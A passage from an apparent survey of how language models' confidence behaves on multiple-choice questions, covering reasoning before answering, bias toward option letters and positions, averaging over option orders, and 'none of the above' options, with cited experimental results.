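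Llama 3.1 8B would have written a letter next on fewer than one question in ten, yet the most probable of the four letters was right 63% of the time. The probabilities of the permitted answers can therefore be informative even when they are tiny, but they aren't always. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an exception. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3 4B started to answer the quoted question instead. A letter was the most likely token in 118 of 120 cases, and the five numbers typically had a combined probability of about $10^{-15}$.

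Rescaling made even this look like an ordinary forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it to 0.62. The average Brier score was then 0.254, still slightly worse than that of a constant 50% forecast, so the added opening improved the ranking but did not produce usable probabilities. Guo, Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling, and treating a median below one half as a warning. This check can be done without knowing the correct answers, but it only shows whether the model is about to give a permitted reply. Outcomes are still needed to test whether the score predicts anything.

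### When the model reasons first

Searching the reply for its letter handles replies that open with other words, but another problem arises when the reply contains reasoning. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven chat models the MMLU questions twice, once asking for the letter alone and once asking for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. They read the letter's probability at the point where the model wrote it. The last two columns include only questions on which a model chose the same letter both times.

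| Model | ECE, direct | ECE, after reasoning | Same letter, direct | Same letter, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

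Average confidence rose for every model, and it rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. ECE over all questions still fell for the two OpenAI models, because reasoning also made them more accurate. In the last two columns, the answers are identical, so accuracy can't change, and ECE rose for all seven models.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) offer an explanation they call implicit answer conditioning. By the time a model writes its answer, the reasoning has usually made clear what the answer will be. If the reasoning has argued for B, B is the obvious next letter whether or not the argument is sound, so B's probability mostly measures agreement with the reasoning.

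The model's uncertainty has moved to an earlier point, where it could have reasoned differently. If $x$ is the question and $r$ a possible piece of reasoning, the overall chance that the model ends up with B is

$$p(\text{B} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{B} \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the model argues for B in six runs out of ten and for C in the other four, and always gives a probability of 0.99 to the letter it argued for. Its confidence is then 0.99 in every run, even though it chooses B only about 60% of the time. Detecting this disagreement between runs requires repeating the question, because the letter probability from a single run doesn't reflect it.

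Welch and colleagues tested vision-language models. They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score orders answers no better than chance and 1 if it puts all right answers ahead of all wrong ones. Their closest test to lettered questions was MMMU-Pro-Vision, a set of expert-level questions shown as images and answered with single tokens. When Qwen3-VL 8B reasoned first, its accuracy rose from 38% to 46%, but the ratio for its answer probability fell from 0.45 to 0.12 and its ECE worsened from 0.485 to 0.525. In the 32B version, the ratio fell just as sharply but ECE improved slightly, so the decline in ranking is the more consistent result on this benchmark.

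The best evidence for their explanation comes from OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures with short free-form answers. They took 3,900 replies from Qwen3-VL 8B in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, replaced each mention with a placeholder, and recalculated the probability of the same answer.

| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
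| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer hidden | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with as many random tokens hidden | 0.210 |

Hiding the answer recovered most of the lost ranking, while hiding random tokens recovered little. The result is less clear for mathematics, where hiding random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it disrupted the calculation. Length doesn't explain the rise in confidence, since confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer.

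The letter's probability still carries some information. Fu and colleagues describe a case where the chosen letter got 94% after a coherent but wrong argument, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. A reader would have to treat 94% as a sign of doubt because the probabilities fall in such a narrow range.

Sampling agreement did better in the experiments of Welch and colleagues. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, reasoning raised the rejection ratio of Qwen3-VL 8B's sampling agreement from 0.11 to 0.43 and cut its ECE from 0.53 to 0.34, which is still a large error. Agreement isn't reliably calibrated after reasoning either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that on mathematics problems it was too low for base models, and too low or too high for chat models depending on the benchmark. Welch and colleagues also cite a finding that reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence.

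## How option order, labels and wording move confidence

Repeating a question or reordering its options can expose uncertainty that a single letter probability misses. The probability of "Canberra" may change with its place on the list, because a model may give more probability to certain labels, such as the letter A, or to certain positions, such as the first. The wording of the options may also affect the probabilities. Most experiments on these effects measure only accuracy, which can stay the same while the model's confidence in each answer changes.

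### How a preference for a letter changes an answer

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found that such preferences were common. Llama 30B answered 53% of MMLU questions correctly with the answer options in their original order. Its accuracy rose to 68% when the right answer was always option A and fell to 41% when it was always option D.

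They model each letter's probability as a product of two parts, rescaled to sum to one:

$$p(\text{letter } i) = \frac{\text{prior}(i) \times \text{content}(i)}{\sum_j \text{prior}(j) \times \text{content}(j)}$$

The prior is the model's preference for letter $i$, regardless of which option it labels. The content part is the probability the model would give that option if it had no preference among letters. Suppose a model gives option X a content probability of 0.6 and option Y 0.4, and its priors are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

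| Order | Letter A | Letter B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | X: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, rescaled to 0.78 | Y: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, rescaled to 0.22 | X |
| Y first | Y: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, rescaled to 0.61 | X: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, rescaled to 0.39 | Y |

The model chooses A both times, so its answer flips from X to Y. Taking the geometric mean of each option's probabilities over the two orders removes the preference for A. The mean is $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.39} = 0.55$ for X and $\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.61} = 0.37$ for Y, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives X its original 0.6. This works because each option is paired with each letter once, so the priors multiply both options by the same amount.

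The letter preference lowers accuracy and separately distorts confidence. Suppose the content probabilities are calibrated, so that X is right on 60% of questions like this one. A model without a letter preference would always choose X, with a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 60%. The biased model chooses X in one order and Y in the other. If both orders are equally common, its accuracy drops to 50% while its average confidence rises to 0.69.

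Changing the order of the options can also change the model's confidence without changing its answer. With content probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the same priors, the model chooses X in both orders, but X's probability is 0.98 when it is labeled A and 0.89 when it is labeled B. Temperature scaling can't remove this effect, because the prior adds a fixed amount to each letter's logit, and dividing the logits by a temperature shrinks that amount and the content signal by the same factor.

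### Averaging over orders, and a cheaper correction

The direct remedy is to ask the question in several orders, match the letters back to the options and average each option's probabilities. Full permutation uses every possible order, so four options need 24 runs and five need 120. Cyclic permutation only rotates the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), so four options need four runs, and each option still appears beside each letter once. Both methods normally use the ordinary mean, which gives X 0.58 in the example above, compared with 0.60 for the geometric mean.

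Zheng and colleagues also propose PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), which estimates the letter prior on a small sample and reuses it for all other questions:

1. Run a few questions, for example 5% of them, in all cyclic orders.
2. For each of these questions, take the geometric mean of each letter's probability over the orders and rescale the results to sum to one. Every option has now stood beside every letter, so the content cancels and the prior remains. In the example, A gets $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.61} = 0.69$ and B gets $\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.39} = 0.29$, which rescale to the priors of 0.7 and 0.3.
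3. Average these priors over the sampled questions.
4. Run every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior and rescale.

If a new question gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, dividing by priors of 0.7 and 0.3 turns these into 0.34 and 0.66, and the answer changes to B. None of the steps requires the correct answers. For 1,000 four-option questions, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Runs |
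|---|---|
| One order | 1,000 |
| PriDe, prior from 5% of questions | 1,150 |
| Cyclic permutation | 4,000 |
| Full permutation | 24,000 |

The PriDe correction mostly changed low-confidence answers, and the new answer had usually been one of the model's top two. Correction by cyclic permutation also overturned confident answers and made the probabilities much more even across the options. PriDe's prior carried over reasonably well from one subject to another, although accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

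### Is it the letter or the position?

In an ordinary prompt, A is always first and D is always last, so a preference for A looks the same as a preference for the first option. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two with GPT-3.5 on MMLU. They measured bias by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies.

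| Labels | Bias (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 67.0% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 66.5% |
| A to D in scrambled order | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Scrambling the option letters so that they no longer matched position hardly changed the models' bias toward certain options, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from a preference for particular letters, and that position has a smaller and less regular effect.

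Removing the labels also changed how the researchers read the models' answers, so the evidence from this test is weaker than it looks. Without letters to choose from, GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' full text. Results also varied between models. Considerable bias remained in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B without labels, and in two Llama 2 models it rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

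Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, dispute the evidence from scrambling. When they shuffled the options together with their letters, the change in bias varied so widely across 11 models that they found the test inconclusive. Replacing the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order made every model less accurate and most models more biased. Shuffling these symbols, or the option texts beside them, changed the bias unpredictably. They concluded that label and position both matter but could not measure how much each contributes.

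*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested legal questions with the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. In contrast to Zheng and colleagues, it found a bias that was "positional first and token-dependent second". The relative strength of the two biases probably differs between models and kinds of question. This matters when choosing a remedy, because new labels can at best remove a preference for the old ones. Rotating the options under fixed letters balances both label and position preferences, and the prior that PriDe estimates also covers both.

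### How often answers change and where they land

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, set aside the question of cause and split the bias into two parts that researchers can measure without knowing the correct answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the list is rotated. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. If $f$ is the share of all answers that falls on each letter and $g$ is the same share for flipping questions only, then

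$$\text{SD}(f) = \text{flip rate} \times \text{SD}(g)$$

The equation is exact because a question adds nothing to the unevenness if the model's answer to it never changes. Over a full rotation of the options, that answer falls on each letter once. The same overall bias can come from many flips that lean slightly towards A or from a few that nearly all land on A.

In one of their examples, Phi-3-mini chose A in all four rotations of a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. It was right only when "heat" stood at A. In the other three rotations, "heat" received probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while the wrong option at A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. A user who saw only one rotation could not tell that the answer depended on the order. Averaging the probabilities across all four would select "heat", with a confidence of at most 0.55.

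Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell consistently as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), while the skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33). Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The gap between those options in the original order separated flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUROC of 0.85. The letter probabilities from a single run can therefore help identify questions whose answers change with option order, but they are less useful for separating flipping questions from those that kept the same wrong answer (AUROC 0.70).

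Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that presents the options in one order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option. The figures are averages over benchmarks with at least four options.

| Method | Accuracy range as the right answer moves | Change in accuracy | Change in share wrong in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
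| Order times its reverse | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order times its reverse | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe mainly reduced the skew and left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining an order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but the answers to many of those questions became consistently wrong, so the share of questions answered wrongly in every order rose more than accuracy did. Because reversal pairs A with D and B with C, it cancels a steady decline in preference from A to D, but not a preference for A and D over B and C.

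### What averaging does to calibration

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured confidence as well as accuracy for two small Qwen3 models on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. They tested each model at normal precision and with its weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. In the table, the value before each arrow is for a single option order, and the value after it is for the average of four cyclic orders.

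| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.68 → 0.58 | 49% → 55% | 0.182 → 0.032 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 4-bit | 0.68 → 0.39 | 35% → 48% | 0.332 → 0.087 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.91 → 0.80 | 67% → 71% | 0.240 → 0.084 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4-bit | 0.90 → 0.75 | 62% → 67% | 0.284 → 0.086 | 0.75 → 0.78 |

At normal precision, both models were overconfident when the options appeared in a single order. Averaging across orders narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy and lowering confidence. The drop in confidence accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in the smaller model and three quarters in the larger one.

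Confidence had to fall, because the highest average can't exceed the average of the highest values. If $p_I(o)$ is the probability of option $o$ in order $I$ and there are $n$ orders, then

$$\max_o \frac{1}{n}\sum_I p_I(o) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_I \max_o p_I(o)$$

The two sides are equal only if the same option has the highest probability, or ties for it, in every order. Otherwise averaging lowers confidence, so it helps overconfident models most. A model that is already calibrated in a single order tends to become underconfident, especially if averaging also makes it more accurate. The correction overshot for the smaller model at 4 bits, which had an average confidence of 0.39 after averaging but was right 48% of the time.

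In that model, a letter preference also hid a loss of ability. Rounding the weights lowered its single-order accuracy by 14 points but left its average confidence unchanged. The model chose A in 78% of cases. Averaging over rotations of the options helped because each rotation put a different option beside A.

Khan and colleagues also used the share of the four option orders whose answer matched the averaged answer as a confidence score. At normal precision, its AUROC was 0.70 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one, slightly better than the letter probability from one order. At 4-bit precision, the smaller model's agreement score had an AUROC of 0.65, against 0.56 for its letter probability. This score is a form of sampling agreement in which the variation comes from option order instead of temperature.

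### How much order matters for current models

High accuracy leaves little room for flips. A question that flips must have at least one wrong answer among its $K$ rotations, so for a model with accuracy $a$, averaged over the rotations,

$$\text{flip rate} \le K(1 - a)$$

A model that answers 95% of four-option questions correctly can change its answer on at most 20% of them when the options are reordered. At an accuracy of 75% or lower, there is no such limit, and a weak model can choose its answers almost entirely by letter. When Khan and colleagues rounded the smaller Qwen3 model's weights to 3 bits, its accuracy fell to chance and it chose A 87% of the time.

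Ok and colleagues asked three recent OpenAI models to answer 535 MMLU questions with a single letter. These models can give different replies to identical prompts, so the researchers also repeated one option order.

| Model | Answer changes across four orders | Two runs of the same order differ | Two different orders differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
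| GPT-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.6-terra changed their answers about as often when the options were reordered as when the same question was repeated. Only GPT-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering. None of the three showed a detectable preference for particular option letters. The test recorded the models' choices but not their probabilities, so it doesn't show whether option order affects their confidence.

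In other 2026 tests, too, weaker or more specialized models mostly had the larger position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. It found a position bias in every typed decision model (a cheaper kind of model that returns a choice with a probability) but in none of the 2026 language models. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) used five-option questions about videos. Only the weak Phi-3.5-Vision clearly favoured the first option, but models at every level of capability chose the last option too rarely.

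Stable accuracy doesn't rule out an effect of option order on confidence. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) tested models that return decisions directly, giving them the same options in two random orders. On tasks whose options form a scale, models made the same choice in both orders on only 58% to 78% of items, and 5 to 10 percentage points of probability moved between options. Accuracy changed by less than one point because gains and losses nearly cancelled. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found the same kind of cancellation in abstention. Position alone switched 7.8% of items between answering and abstaining, but a single fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points.

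### Stated confidence when the options move

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few tests of how option order affects stated confidence. They gave 1,502 MMLU questions to Qwen3-14B, each with its options in four different orders so that the right answer appeared once in each position, and sampled five replies per order. In each reply, the model reasoned, chose an option and stated its confidence on a scale up to 100.

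The model's stated confidence barely depended on the order of the options. After correction for variation between repeated replies, the standard deviation across orders was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model stated about 0.9 for almost every answer, so this stability was not a sign of good self-assessment.

Xi and colleagues then sorted the questions by whether the model's most common answer changed with the order of the options. They compared the model's stated confidence with the score from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates correctness from the model's internal state just before the answer. They also trained two new versions of the model, one to state the probe's score as its confidence and the other to state the share of sampled answers to the question that were correct.

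| Source of confidence | Same right answer in every order | Answer depends on order | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Model trained on probe scores | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Model trained on share correct | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Accuracy was about 98% to 99% in the first group, 42% to 45% in the second and 4% to 7% in the third. It was above zero in the third because individual replies could differ from the most common answer. The original model was very overconfident when its answer depended on option order, and the probe and both trained models gave much lower scores in those cases.

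All four gave higher confidence to answers that were wrong in every order than to answers that changed with the order, even though the changing answers were right far more often. Reordering can reveal that a model is uncertain, but it can't reveal an error the model makes in every order. Averaging over orders has the same limitation, since it leaves confidence high when every order gives the same wrong answer.

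The trained models also show that a small effect of option order is a poor goal by itself. Training on the probe's scores cut ECE from 0.085 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.85. It also doubled the standard deviation of the models' scores across option orders to 0.036, partly because the scores no longer stayed near 0.9.

### Distractors and the wording of options

The choice of distractors should affect letter probabilities, because raising one option's probability lowers the others'. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 4, 1 and 0, the leading option had a probability of 83%. If a more tempting distractor raised the third logit from 1 to 3, that probability would fall to 66%, even with the leading option's own logit unchanged. The lower confidence would be appropriate only if the model also became less accurate on such questions.

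Few experiments seem to vary the plausibility of distractors and then measure calibration. The nearest comparison comes from Xi and colleagues, who tested their models on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question. The original Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 84% on MMLU and 81% on MMLU-Pro, but the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.085 to 0.127. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, average stated confidence was about 0.92 with four options and 0.93 with ten, so it did not fall when there were more wrong options. The questions also differ between the benchmarks, so the result can't be attributed to the distractors alone.

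*Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) kept the right answer last and swapped the first two distractors. On school science questions, models that answered wrongly tended to choose whichever distractor came first. Distractor plausibility is difficult to control. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had models generate alternatives to their own answers and used P(True) to measure how plausible each one was. The more plausible alternatives tended to agree with the original answer, so a highly plausible "distractor" may be another way of stating the same claim.

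An option's wording can also reveal that it is correct. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested whether models could pick the right option on legal questions from the options alone. Rotating the options changed their scores by at most 0.022, so a preference for certain positions did not explain their success. Averaging over orders would not remove a wording clue, because the clue moves with the option. A high letter probability could therefore reflect a recognizable phrase instead of knowledge of the law, though this experiment measured accuracy, not confidence.

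Some options, such as "Both A and B", also refer to different answers when the order changes. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore checked and rewrote these options in three MMLU subjects before shuffling the answers. Shuffling still moved Yi 6B from third place to ninth among the 11 models they tested, so broken references cannot explain all of the sensitivity to order.

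## What happens when "none of the above" is an option

Rescaled letter probabilities can't show whether any listed answer is right, but adding "none of the above" lets a model reject the whole list. To use this option well, the model has to judge whether each answer is good enough on its own, which is a different task from finding the best one.

### From ranking to judging

Suppose a question has three listed answers plus "none", and a model would give each listed answer a 0.05 chance of being right. Only one answer can be right, so the chance that it is missing is

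$$P(\text{none}) = 1 - (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85$$

A model that only ranks the answers would still pick whichever of the three looked slightly better. If we left "none" out and rescaled, each of the three would get 0.33.

"None of the above" is difficult for a model to score because its logit must depend on what the other options contain. An ordinary option's logit can depend on how well its text fits the question, but the words "none of the above" fit every question about equally well. If three listed answers each have a 0.05 chance of being correct, "none" should get 0.85, so its logit must be 2.8 higher than theirs, because $\ln(0.85/0.05) = 2.8$. If one listed answer instead has a 0.90 chance and the other two have 0.04 each, "none" should get 0.02, so its logit must be the lowest, 3.8 below the highest.

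A model that can't reject every option can look confident about a wrong answer. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave two commercial decision models, Jev and Liquid d1, lists with no correct choice. The models chose an option every time, with a mean confidence between 0.49 and 0.87.

### A bias against the option

Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option, (D), of each MMLU question with "none of the above", so "none" was correct only when the original (D) had been. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for option (D) became much less calibrated. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none" too rarely. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that never chooses "none" can't score above 75%.

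Twenty worked examples from the test itself didn't help, although "none" was probably the answer to about five of them, which should have been enough to show that it was a serious option.

This experiment always listed "none" last, so a bias against option (D) could also explain the result. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) varied the position of "none" in questions about videos. Regardless of its position, models recognized that the right answer was missing in only 18% to 30% of cases. The letter probabilities were just as poor an indicator. Across six models, removing the right answer barely lowered confidence in the chosen option, and "none" usually got a probability near zero.

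### Choosing the least incorrect option

A model might fail to choose "none of the above" because it doesn't know the right answer. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by keeping only questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options. They then replaced the right answer with "none". Across seven models, two benchmarks, and prompts with and without worked examples, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose "none" more than 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o reached 60% to 69%.

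They hypothesize that a model may pick the least incorrect option while treating other options as partly correct. In a related test, they asked the models separately whether each wrong option was correct. If a model rejects each wrong answer with probability $s$ and its errors are independent, it rejects the whole list of three with probability $s^3$. The table compares this estimate with the results on MMLU without worked examples.

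| Model | Rejects one wrong answer | Estimate for all three | Chose "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 8% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 7% | 23% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59% | 20% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 39% | 60% |

Six of the seven models chose "none" more often than the estimate predicts. Trouble rejecting individual wrong answers could therefore explain most of their failures, without any bias against "none" itself. The estimate is rough because errors on the same question probably occur together, which would make rejecting all three wrong answers more likely.

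Wang and colleagues ran four follow-up tests of the hypothesis:

- They compared the models' confidence when accepting right and wrong options. For the most convincing wrong option, it was 84% to 99% as high as for the right one. However, they counted only wrong options that the model had already accepted, which makes the two look more alike.
- They replaced the right option with meaningless tokens and told models they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so about 60% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 33%.
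- They returned to questions the models had got wrong and asked for every option that might be correct. The models included the right answer 79% to 94% of the time, but a model that ticked every option would score 100%.
- They replaced the wrong option a model had chosen with meaningless tokens. The model then found the right answer 31% to 58% of the time. Guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%, so the lowest results show no hidden knowledge.

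The second test is the most direct evidence, since it doesn't depend on how models understand the words "none of the above".

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent support. The researchers combined the 20 options from five questions about the same passage into one list and asked models to match each question with its answer. This should not hurt a model that recognizes the right answer, but it should hurt one that relies on eliminating three weak distractors, because it now faces more plausible ones. Accuracy fell from 96% to 92% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 70% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B. The length of the list was not the cause, because no text model did worse than on the ordinary questions when the researchers filled the longer list with answers from other groups of questions instead. Choosing the least incorrect option seems to be mainly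 something weaker models do.

### As the right answer and as a distractor

If "none of the above" were always the right answer, a model could score well by choosing it every time. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, therefore tested 28 chat models on one version where "none" replaced the right answer and another where it replaced a random wrong answer. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

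| Model | Original options | "None" is right | "None" is a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 49% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80% | 21% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 32% | 72% |
| Average of 28 models | 74% | 35% | 67% |

Models that ignored "none" should have scored slightly higher in the last column than in the first, because they had one fewer distractor to consider. Instead, the average fell by six points, which suggests that models sometimes chose "none" over a right answer.

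When "none" was the right answer, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 40 points, but the probability of its chosen letter fell by only 0.03 on average. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the accuracy came from answers after reasoning and the probabilities from direct answers. But unless accuracy fell far less for direct answers, the model became severely overconfident.

The wording of the option also affected accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right 48% of the time with "None of the above" but 38% with "Answer not found". Llama 8B was right 32% and 13% of the time, respectively. Both phrases mean that no listed answer is correct, so a model that judged only the answers would score the same with either.

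Tam and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on questions where "none of the above" was sometimes the right answer and sometimes a distractor. With direct preference optimization, accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when "none" was right and fell from 64% to 55% when it was a distractor. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy rose from 18% to 39% in the first case and fell from 39% to 30% in the second. The model became more likely to choose "none" in general, but the gains were larger than the losses, so it also seems to have become better at telling when the option applied.

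### Questions that stop being clear

Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" can make another option defensible. One MMLU question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus", but if that option is replaced, "an embryo" is a reasonable choice because it is the stage just before.

Researchers disagree about how common this is. Kadavath and colleagues thought the change made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) kept 13,346 of about 14,000 questions. Tam and colleagues accepted an average of 73% of the questions in science and mathematics subjects but only 50% in the social sciences. GPT-4o did most of Tam and colleagues' sorting, and its labels agreed with human ones on 72% of a 200-question sample, so some unclear questions probably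 remained. Kadavath and colleagues' original results may therefore exaggerate the models' failure.

Ambiguity can't explain all of the drop in accuracy. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark and had a clinician check them, which left 68 where "none" was clearly the right answer. On those, accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Three other models lost between 26 and 37 points. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 3 to 19 points, but most of the models' losses are too large to be sampling error.

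Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on familiar patterns than on medical reasoning. But a model could reason correctly about the listed answers and still not choose "none" because it has learned that this option is usually wrong.

### An option that is seldom right

That expectation would be reasonable because, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out, real tests often include such an option but rarely make it the answer. In the original MMLU, Tam and colleagues found the option in only 352 questions, about 2.5%.

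A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose all the listed answers look implausible to a model on 80% of questions where the right answer is missing, and on 2% of questions where it is present. If "none" is right on a quarter of all questions, then seeing only implausible answers should give it a probability of

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.80}{0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.02} = 0.93$$

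If "none" is right on only 1% of questions, the same calculation gives 0.29. So a model could be well calibrated for ordinary exams and still do badly on altered ones.

A low expectation that "none of the above" is correct helps to explain scores below the 25% that guessing would give. On the altered MMLU questions of Sánchez Salido and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was right only 9% of the time, so it must have been avoiding the option. A low expectation also fits the gains from training on altered questions. But the worked examples used by Wang and colleagues always had "none" as the answer, so a model could have succeeded by copying them. With these examples, GPT-3.5 improved from 24% to 49% on MMLU, while Llama 2 13B fell from 17% to 7%, even though the examples should have weakened a low expectation in both models.

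Models may also lose accuracy because they learned to associate published test questions with their original answers. Sánchez Salido and colleagues compared MMLU with a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. The exams differ in other ways, but having seen the questions before seems to explain only a small part of the loss.

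### People also do worse

Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. They also compare the effect to research showing that eyewitnesses tend to identify someone even when they should identify nobody. Accuracy therefore falls for people as well as language models, and some of the fall comes from the format itself.

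The models lost more than half of their average accuracy and the students lost about a third, but the two groups answered different questions. The human results also don't explain why models fail on questions they had answered correctly in every order of the answer options.

Test designers also worry that students can get credit for "none" without knowing the answer. A student who knows that Sydney, Melbourne and Perth are not the capital of Australia can choose "none" without having heard of Canberra. Models can also choose "none" correctly for poor reasons. In *RealFin* (2026), which used finance questions with missing information, eight models chose "none" correctly more often than their written reasoning supported that choice.

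A "none of the above" option can make a test better at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. Tam and colleagues measured how much more often the highest-scoring models answered a question correctly than the lowest-scoring ones. In science and mathematics, the average difference rose from 0.37 to 0.47 when "none" was the right answer.

### Results for newer models

Newer models are better at recognizing when none of the listed answers is correct, but the results depend strongly on the subject. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two models on MetaMedQA, a set of medical questions that includes some with no right answer listed. GPT-4.1-nano recognized that the right answer was missing 19% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 68% of the time. GPT-5.5 still often failed on these questions, even though it was well calibrated on average (ECE of 0.062) and had an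 overall accuracy of 85%.

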